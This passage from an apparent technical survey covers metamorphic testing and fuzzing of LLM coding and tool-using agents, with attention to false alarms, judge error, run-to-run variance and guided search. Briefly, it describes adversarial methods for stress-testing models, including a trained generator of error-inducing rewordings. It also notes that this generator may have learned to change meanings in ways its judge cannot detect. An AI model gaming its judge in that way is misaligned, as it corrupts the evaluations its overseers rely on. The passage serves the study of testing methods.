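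A stronger model can help sort the failures. If a different pipeline passes the original tests when given the failed mutant, the mutant can still be read as the original request, and the pipeline under test is probably at fault. If every available pipeline fails, the mutant may be invalid or just hard, and a person has to decide which.

### False alarms in a large study

The largest set of audited failures comes from Cho and colleagues. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 different relations from them. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three LLMs. The tasks were answering questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities.

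The authors then read more than 900 of the reported violations and found that about 62% were real faults and roughly 38% were false alarms. They had picked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones. The 38% is therefore an average across these combinations, not the share of false alarms among all the reported violations.

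That is far from the 0.8% of Lyu and colleagues, but they sampled from mutants, while Cho and colleagues sampled from failures, where invalid mutants are more common. Cho and colleagues also made rougher changes. Some were random character edits, and the more complex ones were generated with Hermes 2, an open model they had not formally validated for this task.

Invalid changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One operator, meant to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?", turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is hard to recognise. For relations where the answer should change, the operator sometimes changed the input too little.

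Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Cho and colleagues used embedding similarity to decide whether two free-text answers agreed, and it sometimes failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying the same thing. This accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In the task about relations, 24% arose because more than one answer was right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. As Terragni puts it, the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. Comparing outputs wasn't a problem in the task about whether one sentence follows from another, because there are only three possible answers and a program can compare them exactly. Coding pipelines with a test suite are similar, so the main concern there is whether the mutant is valid.

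The 38% false-positive rate isn't unusual for language tasks. Cho and colleagues list rates from 15 earlier comparisons, ranging from 0% to 57%, with the highest in translation. Terragni concludes that LLMs make the problem neither worse nor better.

Repeating the test doesn't remove the invalid mutants. Cho and colleagues ran each failing pair nine more times. Of the false alarms caused by a bad input change, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense, because a changed question gets a changed answer every time, while a real weakness may show up in only some runs. Lyu and colleagues count a mutant as a failure only if all ten runs fail. This rule is good at removing chance failures, but if coding pipelines behave like the models in the larger study, it would also keep invalid mutants about twice as often as real faults.

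### When the seed is already ambiguous

Everything so far assumes that the seed has one meaning to preserve. Chen and colleagues study ambiguous questions, such as "When did the team win the championship?" with no hint of which team or championship. A common way to detect such questions is to have an LLM reword them several times and check whether the answers disagree. Chen and colleagues argue that this method is flawed because a model has to interpret a question to reword it. The new version tends to contain only the interpretation the model picked, so the ambiguity is lost before it can be measured.

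To test this, they compared LLM rewording with small edits guided by signals from inside the model, using questions about images. They scored both methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would give 0.5. The small edits scored 0.708 and LLM rewording scored 0.637. Answers to LLM rewordings of ambiguous questions varied less than repeated answers to the unchanged questions.

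They also gave an LLM a fixed list of rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and compared its results with those of a simple program that applied the same rules. The program did better on all four datasets, but only by 0.013 to 0.04. Both experiments used models with three or four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and neither involved code.

If the effect carries over to coding problems, some mutants are easier than their seeds. Suppose a seed contains the phrase "the n-th Fibonacci number" and GPT-4o rewrites it as "return the n-th Fibonacci number, counting the first 1 as number 1". If the tests use the same numbering, the planner no longer has to guess, and the test is weak evidence of how the pipeline copes with vague requests. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. GPT-4o could also choose a numbering that differs from the tests', and a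 pipeline that followed the reworded request correctly would then fail them.

When rewording a request changes the result, either the request or the pipeline could be at fault. Chen and colleagues treat changed answers as a sign that the question is ambiguous, while Lyu and colleagues treat much the same observation as a sign that the pipeline is fragile.

One can argue that the request is at fault. If it has two legitimate readings, a program that follows either is reasonable, and the tests only reflect which one the benchmark's author had in mind. A better planner or coder can't recover information the user never gave. Counting these failures would also reward a pipeline for learning the habits of the benchmark's authors.

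However, people write vague requests all the time, and a pipeline that can't handle them isn't much use. If a pipeline chooses one numbering for "return the n-th Fibonacci number" and another for "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence", a user who makes a trivial change in wording gets a program that behaves differently, with no warning that the request was ambiguous. This is a problem even if both programs are defensible.

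Both arguments have merit, but a tester can often tell the cases apart by looking at the output. If the failed Fibonacci program gives the right numbers shifted by one place, it probably follows the other reading of the request. If it crashes at n = 0 or returns numbers that aren't in the sequence, it is wrong under any reading. A tester can put the shifted programs in a separate category, as evidence that the pipeline interprets requests inconsistently but not that it writes bad code.

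The best response to a request with two readings may be a question rather than a program. Chen and colleagues list three reasonable options for a system that has noticed an ambiguity: ask the user, answer each interpretation, or state which one it is assuming. Only asking gets the missing information before the work starts. A user can answer "Should the sequence start with 0 or 1?" in a few seconds, while a wrong choice can end up in a program that passes its own tests, because the tester agent may share the coder's misreading. Asking matters even more when agents book, pay for or delete things, since the user may not be able to undo the result.

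It is hard to know when to ask the user for clarification. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues' detector caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions (about 70%) and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones (about 26%). These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same data. Many of the ambiguous questions the detector missed produced at most two different answers however they were worded, which suggests that the model interpreted each question in only one way. Many of the clear questions it flagged required counting objects in a picture, and the answers varied because the task was hard. A pipeline that interrupted a quarter of clear requests would annoy its users, so for minor ambiguities it may be better to state the assumption and continue.

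Benchmarks that only run the finished program can't give credit for clarifying questions, because a question fails every test. To do so, a benchmark would need seed requests with known ambiguities and a simulated user who can answer. It would also need clear requests on which asking lowers the score, since otherwise a pipeline that always asks would get a perfect score.

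## Telling a real failure from chance

A failure on a valid mutant can still come from a wrong verdict by the oracle or from randomness in the pipeline.

### Judging a single run

A test suite almost always gives the same verdict when it checks the same program twice, so any variation between runs comes from the pipeline. Tests can also be used to evaluate agents that repair existing software. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from GitHub projects, an agent succeeds if automated tests pass after its changes.

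For agents that book or buy things, the final state of the environment takes the place of the tests. *ReliabilityBench* describes a task by a written request, a starting state $S_0$, a set of tools and a verifier $v$. The verifier compares the final state $S_f$ with the starting one and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. An "action metamorphic relation" is a metamorphic relation that applies to the final state. For most rewordings, the verdict should simply stay the same:

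$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$$

Here $S'_f$ is the final state after the reworded request. The equation also holds when both runs fail, so matching verdicts alone are not enough.

A verifier checks only what its author thought to check. The flight-booking verifier checks that the right flight is confirmed in the right passenger's name, so an agent could apparently book a second flight by mistake and still pass. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) guards against such side effects. Its agents read photos and screenshots and act in simulated phone apps. An agent scores zero on a task if it changes any database table the task doesn't involve.

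Their score otherwise gives partial credit, combining the share of the agent's changes that were expected with the share of the expected changes that the agent made. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.865 out of 1, but a stricter review passed only 41.5% of its runs. Misreading one name lowers the score only slightly, even if it sends an invitation to the wrong person. A tester who wants to turn such a score into a pass or fail should therefore set the threshold before seeing any results.

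Without tests or a verifier, a tester can compare the outputs for the seed and the mutant, for example by running both generated programs on the same inputs. But the outputs can also differ by chance. If a pipeline writes a correct program with probability p, two runs on the same request produce one correct and one incorrect program with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% at p = 0.8. A disagreement between seed and mutant is therefore weak evidence of a real failure until the tester knows how often two runs on the seed disagree.

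### How often LLM judges are wrong

Some outcomes are hard to check with a program, such as whether the agent followed every detail of an instruction. For these, Ma and colleagues use an LLM judge that reads the whole run and passes it only if it meets five criteria. To choose the judge, they had three experts label the same 100 runs and compared four models' verdicts with the majority label.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Good runs it failed | Bad runs it passed |
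|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 27% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 7% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 41% | 4% |

Two experts agreed on 89% of the runs on average, and the best judges agreed with the experts nearly as often. But judges that agree with the experts about equally often make very different mistakes. Ma and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which rarely passes a bad run. Its strictness has a large effect on the scores. The agent based on Qwen 3.5-27B passed 34.9% of its tasks under this judge and 47.3% under the Qwen judge, though the ranking of the agents hardly changed. A tester who switched judges between the seeds and the mutants could therefore mistake a 12-point difference between judges for an effect of the wording.

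Using one judge throughout avoids that problem, but the judge's errors still make the measured effect smaller than the true one. With the error rates of Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the table, a true fall in the pass rate from 90% to 20% would be measured as a fall from about 66% to 17%.

This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both wordings, which may not be true. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) made requests vaguer without changing the correct sequence of tool calls. Six LLM judges then rated agents' tool calls, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of a program that had the correct sequence. They scored the match on a scale where 100% is perfect and, by their estimate, unrelated ratings would get about 50%. When the judges didn't see the correct sequence, the match fell from about 95% on the easy requests to 84% on the hard ones for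 one of the stronger agents, and from about 87% to 70% for the weakest.

A vaguer mutant can produce more apparent failures simply because it makes the judge less accurate. A valid mutant has the same correct outputs as its seed, so the tester can easily guard against this by showing the judge the seed's request when grading outputs from either one.

Adding more judges may not help much. On hard requests without the correct sequence, the combined verdict of all six judges matched the program 79.5% of the time, and the best single judge matched it 79.8% of the time. The judges probably make many of the same mistakes. Part of the problem was the prompt, which set full marks as the default rating. With a default of 0.5, the match rate on hard requests rose from 70.6% to 76.2% for the weakest agent, but by at most one percentage point for the three strongest.

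Judges can also miss faults buried in a long transcript. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, edited 16 agent transcripts to break the grading rules and another 16 to meet them. Each of the four judges got between three and six of the 32 wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations, the most of any judge, though with so few transcripts the difference between judges could be due to chance.

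### How much identical runs differ

Even with a perfect oracle, a pipeline's results would still vary randomly from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by attempting all 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks ten times in each of twelve setups, for 60,000 attempts in total. The setups combined three models, two pieces of agent software and two temperature settings. Papers usually report the share of tasks solved in a single pass through the benchmark. The gap in this share between the best and worst of a setup's ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the setups.

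Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation here either. At temperature zero, one setup with Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Someone who ran it twice without changing anything could have reported an improvement of about five percentage points.

These totals understate how often individual tasks change, because gains and losses cancel out. If the results on different tasks are independent, the expected share D of tasks on which two passes disagree follows from the number of tasks N and the standard deviation σ of the total:

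$$D = 2N\sigma^2$$

The median standard deviation in the twelve setups was 1.5 points, which gives D = 2 × 500 × 0.015² ≈ 22%. So in a typical setup, more than one task in five probably changes its result between two identical passes. Ma and colleagues report a standard deviation below 1.3 points for repeated runs on their 258 tasks, but by the same formula, almost 9% of the tasks could still change from one run to the next.

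Bjarnason and colleagues showed how small the first difference between two runs can be. In one task, the agent had to add a method to part of the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. If the two runs had started from different wordings, a tester might have wrongly blamed the wording for the failure.

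Rewording a request changes the tokens from the start, so even a harmless rewording can send the agent down a different path. The reworded run is then much like another random sample, and its result may be better or worse than the first.

This matters most for the choice of seeds. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt in the agent software used for its training, but solved only 15.5% on all of five attempts. If a tester kept every task that the agent solved once as a seed and ran each four more times without changing a word, only 15.5/34.4, or about 45%, would pass all four. More than half of the seeds would fail at least once for reasons unrelated to rewording.

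Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, found the same kind of noise in a four-agent pipeline that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One agent ranks the candidate diseases. The other three then check the top candidate, propose a follow-up test and write a summary, and they can't affect the ranking. Chen removed these three one at a time in two versions of the pipeline and reran it on 624 patients. The share of patients with the correct disease ranked first should have stayed the same, but the changes ranged from −1.8 to +2.4 points. The largest change followed the removal of the agent that writes the summary, and in an ordinary study, researchers might have concluded that writing summaries makes diagnosis worse. The share changed because the ranking agent ran again each time, at a temperature of 0.3.

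### Separating the wording from chance

If many tasks are run in many wordings, one can ask how much of the variation in the results comes from the wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of common benchmarks and split the variance in two. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, i the question and j the wording:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y \mid i]\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(Y \mid i)\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

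The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when a model answers the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Romanou and colleagues call the second term's share of the total "brittleness", which reached about half for some models.

However, they ran each wording only once, so the second term also includes run-to-run noise. They acknowledge this and treat the term as an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound can be very loose. Suppose wording has no effect on a pipeline, and it passes each task with probability 0.8. With many wordings per task, some will fail by chance, and almost all the variance will fall in the second term. The pipeline would then get a brittleness score close to 100%.

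To separate the two, let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the pipeline passes task i in wording j. The second term is then itself a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_j(p_{ij})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\big]$$

The left part is the effect of the wording and the right part is noise. A single run gives only a pass or a fail, and a pass could come from a wording that always works or from one that works 60% of the time, so no analysis of single runs can separate the two parts.

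Running each wording twice is enough to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from chance and how much comes from wording. The variation from chance is half the rate at which two runs of the same wording disagree, and the total variation is half the rate at which runs of different wordings of the same task disagree. If those rates are 12% and 20%, chance contributes 0.06 of the total of 0.10, and wording contributes the remaining 0.04. Chance would then account for 60% of what looked like sensitivity to wording.

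### Requiring all ten runs to fail

The decomposition describes a whole benchmark, while a fuzzer has to decide about one mutant at a time. Lyu and colleagues require all ten runs to fail. If the runs are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^{10}$$

This is one minus the pass@10 of the mutant.

| Chance of passing a single run | Chance that all ten runs fail |
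|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.00000001% |

If the rewording has no effect, the mutant has the same p as the seed, and the right-hand column is the rate of false alarms. The rule works very well for seeds that the pipeline solves at least half the time but poorly for those it solves only occasionally, so its reliability depends on the definition of "already solved". If one success in ten attempts were enough to make a problem a seed, a problem with p = 0.1 would qualify 65% of the time, and an unchanged copy of it would then have a 35% chance of being recorded as a failure. False alarms become more likely when a search tries many mutants, because each one could fail all ten runs by chance.

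The same column shows that the rule is as lenient as pass@10. If a rewording cuts the pass rate from 90% to 20%, the rule records a failure only 11% of the time, and it misses even a drop from 90% to 5% in 40% of cases. A count of recorded failures therefore leaves out most rewordings that make a pipeline much worse without breaking it completely.

The benchmark average is the wrong number for p. DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of single runs in the setup described above. If every task had that chance of passing, all five runs would fail on 12% of the tasks. The actual figure was 47%, because the model almost always fails some tasks and almost always passes others. For the same reason, a few seeds with a low pass rate can produce most of the false alarms even if the average pass rate over all seeds is high.

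The runs may also not be independent. *ReliabilityBench* warns that repeated runs often aren't, though it ran each condition only twice on 20 tasks, too few runs to measure how dependent they are. For example, if all ten runs start within a minute and a tool they depend on is down, they fail together, and the formula for ten independent failures doesn't apply. It helps to spread the runs out over time and reset any stored memory between them.

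### Comparing the seed with the mutant

The rule for ten failures doesn't account for how the seed performs now. A better test runs the seed and the mutant equally often and compares them. The table shows three possible results from ten runs of each. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. It comes from Fisher's exact test, which treats the passes as randomly distributed among the 20 runs.

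| Seed passes | Mutant passes | Does the ten-failure rule record a failure? | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No | 0.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes | 3% |
| 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes | 21% |

The rule misses the clearest of the three differences and records the one that chance could easily explain. Comparing a mutant with its seed takes more runs, since the seed needs ten of its own. Several mutants can share those seed runs, but if the seed gets unusually lucky in them, all of the mutants look worse.

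The runs on the seed have to be new. If a tester picks seeds because they passed and reuses those passing runs in the comparison, the mutants can only do as well or worse. Alternating between seed and mutant runs also helps, so that a slow server or a silent update to the model affects both.

A rerun control puts the unchanged seed through the whole procedure as if it were a mutant. Any recorded failure must then be due to chance or an oracle error. Tran's catalogue of text changes already includes an operator for this, which returns the text unchanged. If the real mutants produce 60 failures and the same number of unchanged copies produce 20, about 40 can be attributed to the rewording, although the comparison doesn't show which ones.

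Dev and colleagues' results show how such a control can change a conclusion. They tested LLM judges on texts with altered layout, such as extra blank lines, and concluded that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does. When the judges graded student essays from 1 to 6, the average share of correct grades after the three kinds of layout change was 35%, 52.5% and 40%. But the share was 37.5% for unchanged copies of the essays. The judges were about equally unreliable without any change, so the essay results are little evidence that layout matters. On a benchmark of harmful content, the share was 68% for unchanged copies and 50% to 62% after layout changes, so layout may have a real effect there. Each test used only about ten texts.

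To find out whether rewording lowers the overall pass rate, a tester can run each seed and its mutant once and compare the results with McNemar's test. The test counts only the pairs in which the result changed, because two passes or two failures carry no information about the difference. If rewording had no effect, about half of the changed pairs should go from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

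Two comparisons by Chen show what the test can distinguish. The first is a rerun without the checking agent, which can't affect the ranking. The second compares the ranking with and without the LLM. Chen reports the losses and gains for the second, and the other counts can be calculated from the published totals.

| | Rerun without the checking agent | Adding the LLM to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
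| Correct both times | 238 | 220 |
| Correct, then wrong (loss) | 34 | 35 |
| Wrong, then correct (gain) | 23 | 176 |
| Wrong both times | 329 | 691 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 19% | less than 1 in 10²² |

The number of losses is almost the same in both columns. In the first comparison, 34 patients lost a correct diagnosis and 23 gained one, a split that coin tosses could easily produce. The 23 gains show that most of the losses are ordinary variation, though the losses alone might have suggested that the checking agent was important. In the second column, the gains outnumber the losses five to one.

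If a study starts only from tasks the pipeline has solved and then runs only the mutants, it cannot detect gains. It counts failures like the 34 but has no gains to compare them with. Rerunning the seeds fixes this, because some seeds will now fail while their mutants pass.

McNemar's test takes one pair of results per task. With ten runs of each wording, a tester should instead calculate the difference in pass rate for each task and then test whether the average difference differs from zero. Treating the ten runs as ten separate tasks would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

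The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated it for two agents compared by their total scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

complete passes through the benchmark. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 2 passes for a difference of five points, 9 for two points and 36 for one point. Pairing the tasks doesn't remove this noise, since each run is still a separate draw. Small differences are therefore expensive to establish, whether they come from a rewording or from a repair, and a repaired pipeline needs the same kind of control.

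## How search chooses the next input to try

Testing every mutant ten times requires many runs, and most rewordings don't harm a good pipeline. A guided search tries to save runs by using the results so far to decide which input to change next. It bases that decision on a score called a fitness function.

### One round of the search

In the fuzzing loop of Lyu and colleagues, the pool of solved problems grows into a set of family trees, with an original problem at the top of each, its rewordings below it, and their rewordings below them. To choose where to continue, the search uses MCTS-Explore, a method from earlier work on fuzzing LLMs. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to examine. In its basic form, the search starts at the top of the tree and keeps moving to the child with the highest value of

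$$\frac{r}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here r is the total reward from earlier visits to the child, n is the number of those visits, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours wordings that have led to high scores, and the second favours wordings that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has visited a parent 12 times. The first child has an average reward of 0.3 over ten visits, and the second has an average of 0.1 over two. Their values are 0.55 and 0.66, so the search goes to the second child despite its lower average.

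MCTS-Explore extends this by sometimes stopping partway down a tree, so that an older wording gets another turn, and by reducing the reward for long chains of rewordings.

The search still picks the rewording operator at random, so it would use Condense and Insert equally often even if Condense caused far more failures. After the usual ten runs, it drops the branch if every run failed and otherwise scores the mutant. It also drops a branch after selecting the same problem 15 times.

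If every pipeline run counts as a query, the budget of 10,000 queries allows 1,000 mutants, or ten for each problem in a pool of 100. Ten tries per problem are probably too few for a tree search to identify promising branches.

### What the score rewards

The score is the sum of two parts. The code reward is the drop in the pass rate from the original problem to the mutant:

$$R_C = \frac{s - \hat{s}}{n}$$

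Here n is the number of runs, which is ten, s is the number of runs on the original that pass the tests, and $\hat{s}$ is the same for the mutant. The plan reward measures how much the planner's output changed, using the cosine similarity between the embeddings $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ of the two plans in run i:

$$R_P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \cos(\hat{p}_i, p_i)\right)$$

Suppose the pipeline passes 8 of 10 runs on the original and 6 of 10 on the mutant, and the plans have an average similarity of 0.9. The code reward is 0.2 and the plan reward is 0.1, so the mutant scores 0.3.

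The plan reward is useful when the pass rate doesn't change. If the original and the mutant both pass every run, the code reward is zero, but a different plan may still be a sign that the next rewording will lower the pass rate.

Two plans almost never have the same text, even when the pipeline plans twice for the same request. The plan reward is therefore nearly always positive, and the rule "keep the mutant if its score is above zero" filters very little. If the original passed all ten runs, the code reward can't be negative, so the search keeps practically every mutant that it hasn't already recorded as a failure. If the original passed eight runs and the plans have a similarity of at least 0.9, the search discards a mutant only when it passes nine or ten runs. A mutant that makes no difference, with a true pass rate of 0.8, would then stay in the pool 62% of the time.

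Subtracting a baseline could fix this. If two plans for the unchanged request have an average similarity of 0.92, and the mutant's similarity is 0.9, the rewording accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.1 drop in similarity.

The score still affects which mutants the tree search returns to, but the ranking is noisy too. If the original and the mutant both have a true pass rate of 0.8, the mutant will pass at least two fewer of its ten runs than the original about 20% of the time. Originals that passed unusually many of their first ten runs by chance cause a more systematic error. If an original with a true pass rate of 0.5 passed eight, its mutants will get an average code reward of 0.3 even if the wording has no effect, so the search will keep returning to that problem.

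Invalid mutants also tend to score well. A mutant that describes a different task should lead to a different plan and to programs that fail the original tests, so both rewards go up. Its descendants inherit the changed meaning, and the search uses more of its budget on them.

Lyu and colleagues don't compare their search with random rewording. Their experiments show that the whole procedure finds failures, but a tester who reworded the same problems at random might have found nearly as many with the same ten runs and the same tests.

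### Building requests from features

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) build each request from a list of features instead of starting from an existing request. They use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. They tested two in-car assistants that recommend places to visit, one an industrial system from BMW, and also tested whether standalone models respond unsafely to harmful requests.

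For the in-car assistants, the features cover content (such as venue type, cuisine and minimum rating), style (such as politeness and slang) and disturbances (such as missing words or "hm"). The 13 features allow about 11.7 million combinations. An LLM turns each combination into a sentence. For instance, "bar, Italian, rating 4, polite, no disturbance" becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

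The search starts with 20 random combinations of features and runs the assistant on each. It then picks the combinations with the worst responses as parents and swaps features between them. An Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 might produce a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Some features also change at random, and fixed rules remove nonsense such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. The search keeps the 20 most promising requests and repeats the process.

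The algorithm uses two scores to pick promising requests. An LLM judge rates the assistant's reply, and a program checks how well the recommended place matches the requested features. A request can score badly on one and well on the other, so the algorithm first keeps requests for which no other request scores worse on both. It breaks ties in favour of requests whose scores differ from the rest.

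Unlike rewording, this search changes the right answer. The program can still determine that answer from the features the request was supposed to contain, but the generated sentence doesn't always contain them. Two experts reviewed 50 generated requests and judged an average of 93.5% valid.

The LLM judge is a weaker point. Sorokin and colleagues compared it with the majority verdict of ten people from BMW, and it got an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly with the share of cases the judge should have flagged that it did flag. If the judge is unreliable, a search for low ratings may find some requests that the judge gets wrong.

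### Using what the agent looks up

U-Fuzz, the tool for testing agents with stored memory, guides its search without using the pass or fail results. Meng and colleagues first make sure that the search tries every available kind of change. They list "mutation obligations", each a combination of a seed, an operator and a target. If the question is "Where does Emma live?" and the memory also records where Bob and Carol live, then replacing Emma with Bob, replacing Emma with Carol and deleting Emma's record are three separate obligations.

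An obligation stays in the queue until it has produced a valid mutant and the agent has run on that mutant, or until a fixed number of attempts have failed. U-Fuzz generates extra variants only after that. This prevents the search from using most of its budget on one productive operator, which can easily happen when it chooses inputs by score alone.

After each run, U-Fuzz looks at the ranked list of records that the agent retrieved and computes three signals:

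- Coverage is the share of the retrieved records that the search had not reached before in that round.
- Novelty is 1 if the ordered list is new in that round and 0 if it isn't.
- Divergence measures how much a meaning-preserving change altered the ranking, with more weight on the top of the list.

With four retrieved records, swapping the first two gives a divergence of 0.1, while swapping the last two gives 0.03. This makes sense because the agent is more likely to rely on the top record.

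U-Fuzz keeps a mutant if it has any coverage or novelty, and ranks the reworded ones by the average of the three signals. If a rewording retrieves four records that the search has already reached, but with the first two swapped into a new order, its priority is (0 + 1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. This filter is also generous, since any new order is enough to keep a mutant in the pool. But a memory lookup is probably more repeatable than a written plan, so a new order of records is better evidence than a change in the plan that the rewording had an effect.

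U-Fuzz doesn't use failure results to guide its search, so it may waste runs on changes that shuffle the records without doing any harm. However, an incorrect verdict or an unlucky run can't misdirect the search, as it can with the code reward of Lyu and colleagues.

Signals like these require access to the agent's internals. When the retrieved records are hidden, U-Fuzz keeps mutants whose answers are unlike any earlier answer in the round. For agents that rely on tools rather than memory, *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sequence of tool calls as the signal. Code coverage would be a weak signal for these agents, because much the same code runs around the model whichever tool it picks.

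### Training a model to write the rewordings

A search over rewordings has to start again for each new seed. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write rewordings that are likely to cause errors. Most of the effort goes into training, after which each new rewording takes a single call to the trained model. The paper targets models that answer factual questions, not agent pipelines.

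During training, the model writes several rewordings of each question, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the first stage, a rewording gets no reward if a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, labels its meaning as changed. Otherwise it gets one point, plus up to one more for differing from the other rewordings of the same question. In the second stage, a target model answers the reworded question. The rewording gets up to two extra points depending on how wrong the answer is, but its total reward drops to zero if the answer is correct.

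Without the first stage, the model would change the meaning so often that it would rarely earn any reward in the second. The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the target. The two failure columns cover only questions that the target answered correctly in their original wording.

| Model that writes the rewordings | Rewordings judged to keep the meaning | Questions that fail with one rewording | Questions that fail with at least one of five |
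|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.7% | 34.0% | 73.7% |
| First stage only | 80.4% | 39.3% | 75.7% |
| Both stages | 87.5% | 55.1% | 87.0% |

Training raised the failure rate for one rewording by 21 percentage points, but only part of that increase came from harder rewordings. A rewording that changes the meaning is invalid and can't count as a failure, so a model that keeps the meaning more often finds more failures even if its rewordings are no harder. Dividing the failure rate by the share of valid rewordings gives a rough failure rate per valid rewording of 53% before training and 63% after. On that estimate, about 12 of the 21 points come from more valid rewordings and the other 9 from harder ones.

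The same judge, DeepSeek-V3, rewarded the model for keeping the meaning and produced the 87.5% figure. The model may partly have learned to change the meaning in ways DeepSeek-V3 doesn't detect, which would make some of the failures invalid.

Training against an agent pipeline would take much more computation, since every reward would require at least one complete run. An option that takes less is to train against a small model and hope that the rewordings transfer. Yu and colleagues trained against Qwen2.5-3B, and on TruthfulQA, one rewording from the resulting model made GPT-5 fail on 6.2% of the questions it had answered correctly. So the rewordings transfer, but they cause far fewer failures in a stronger model.

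### Does guidance find more failures?

Meng and colleagues gave each method the same seeds and the same budget of 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. The table shows the results for an agent that uses the memory system Mem0, averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Different failures found | Share of memory records reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 40% |
| An LLM writes and selects the changes | 22.0 | 47% |
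| An LLM predicts which changes will cause failures | 23.3 | 41% |
| Guided by coverage only | 27.7 | 59% |
| U-Fuzz | 45.3 | 62% |

U-Fuzz found 3.6 times as many failures as random changes did. It also found the most failures with the other three memory systems and on a second benchmark, finding 3.1 to 4.3 times as many as random changes did.

In the last two rows, coverage-only guidance reached almost as many records as U-Fuzz but found far fewer failures. Reaching a record once shows only that the agent can retrieve it, but many failures appear only when the same record is requested in a different way or has changed.

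Asking an LLM to predict failures barely helped with Mem0. With Graphiti, another memory system, it exposed fewer failures (23.3) than letting the LLM select changes without predictions (27.3).

These results don't show how well guidance would work for rewording alone. Rewording is only one of U-Fuzz's six types of change. Even the version that changed only the question used three of them, and it found 33.0 failures with Mem0. U-Fuzz also differs from the random method in both its obligations and its feedback, so the 3.6 figure reflects their combined effect.

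Sorokin and colleagues report that, in the first study, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods, and up to 4.3 times. The other methods included combining features at random and combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the possible combinations of any four features.

A larger follow-up gave more mixed results. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran over a million tests on 18 combinations of system and model, and added assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. Guided search found significantly more failures than random and combinatorial testing in most of the 18. On BMW's car-control prototype, though, it had a significant advantage with only one of the three models. With GPT-5 on that prototype, two guided versions found 31 and 29 failures, while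 random testing found 32 and combinatorial testing 36.

Once the original STELLAR finds a combination that fails, it produces many similar ones, so a long list of failures may have only a few causes. The follow-up addresses this with STELLAR-D, which keeps an archive of earlier failures and gives requests a better score the further they are from it. STELLAR-D also regularly replaces some of the requests that didn't fail with new random ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

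The table shows the average number of failures found in two hours with GPT-5 as the model.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
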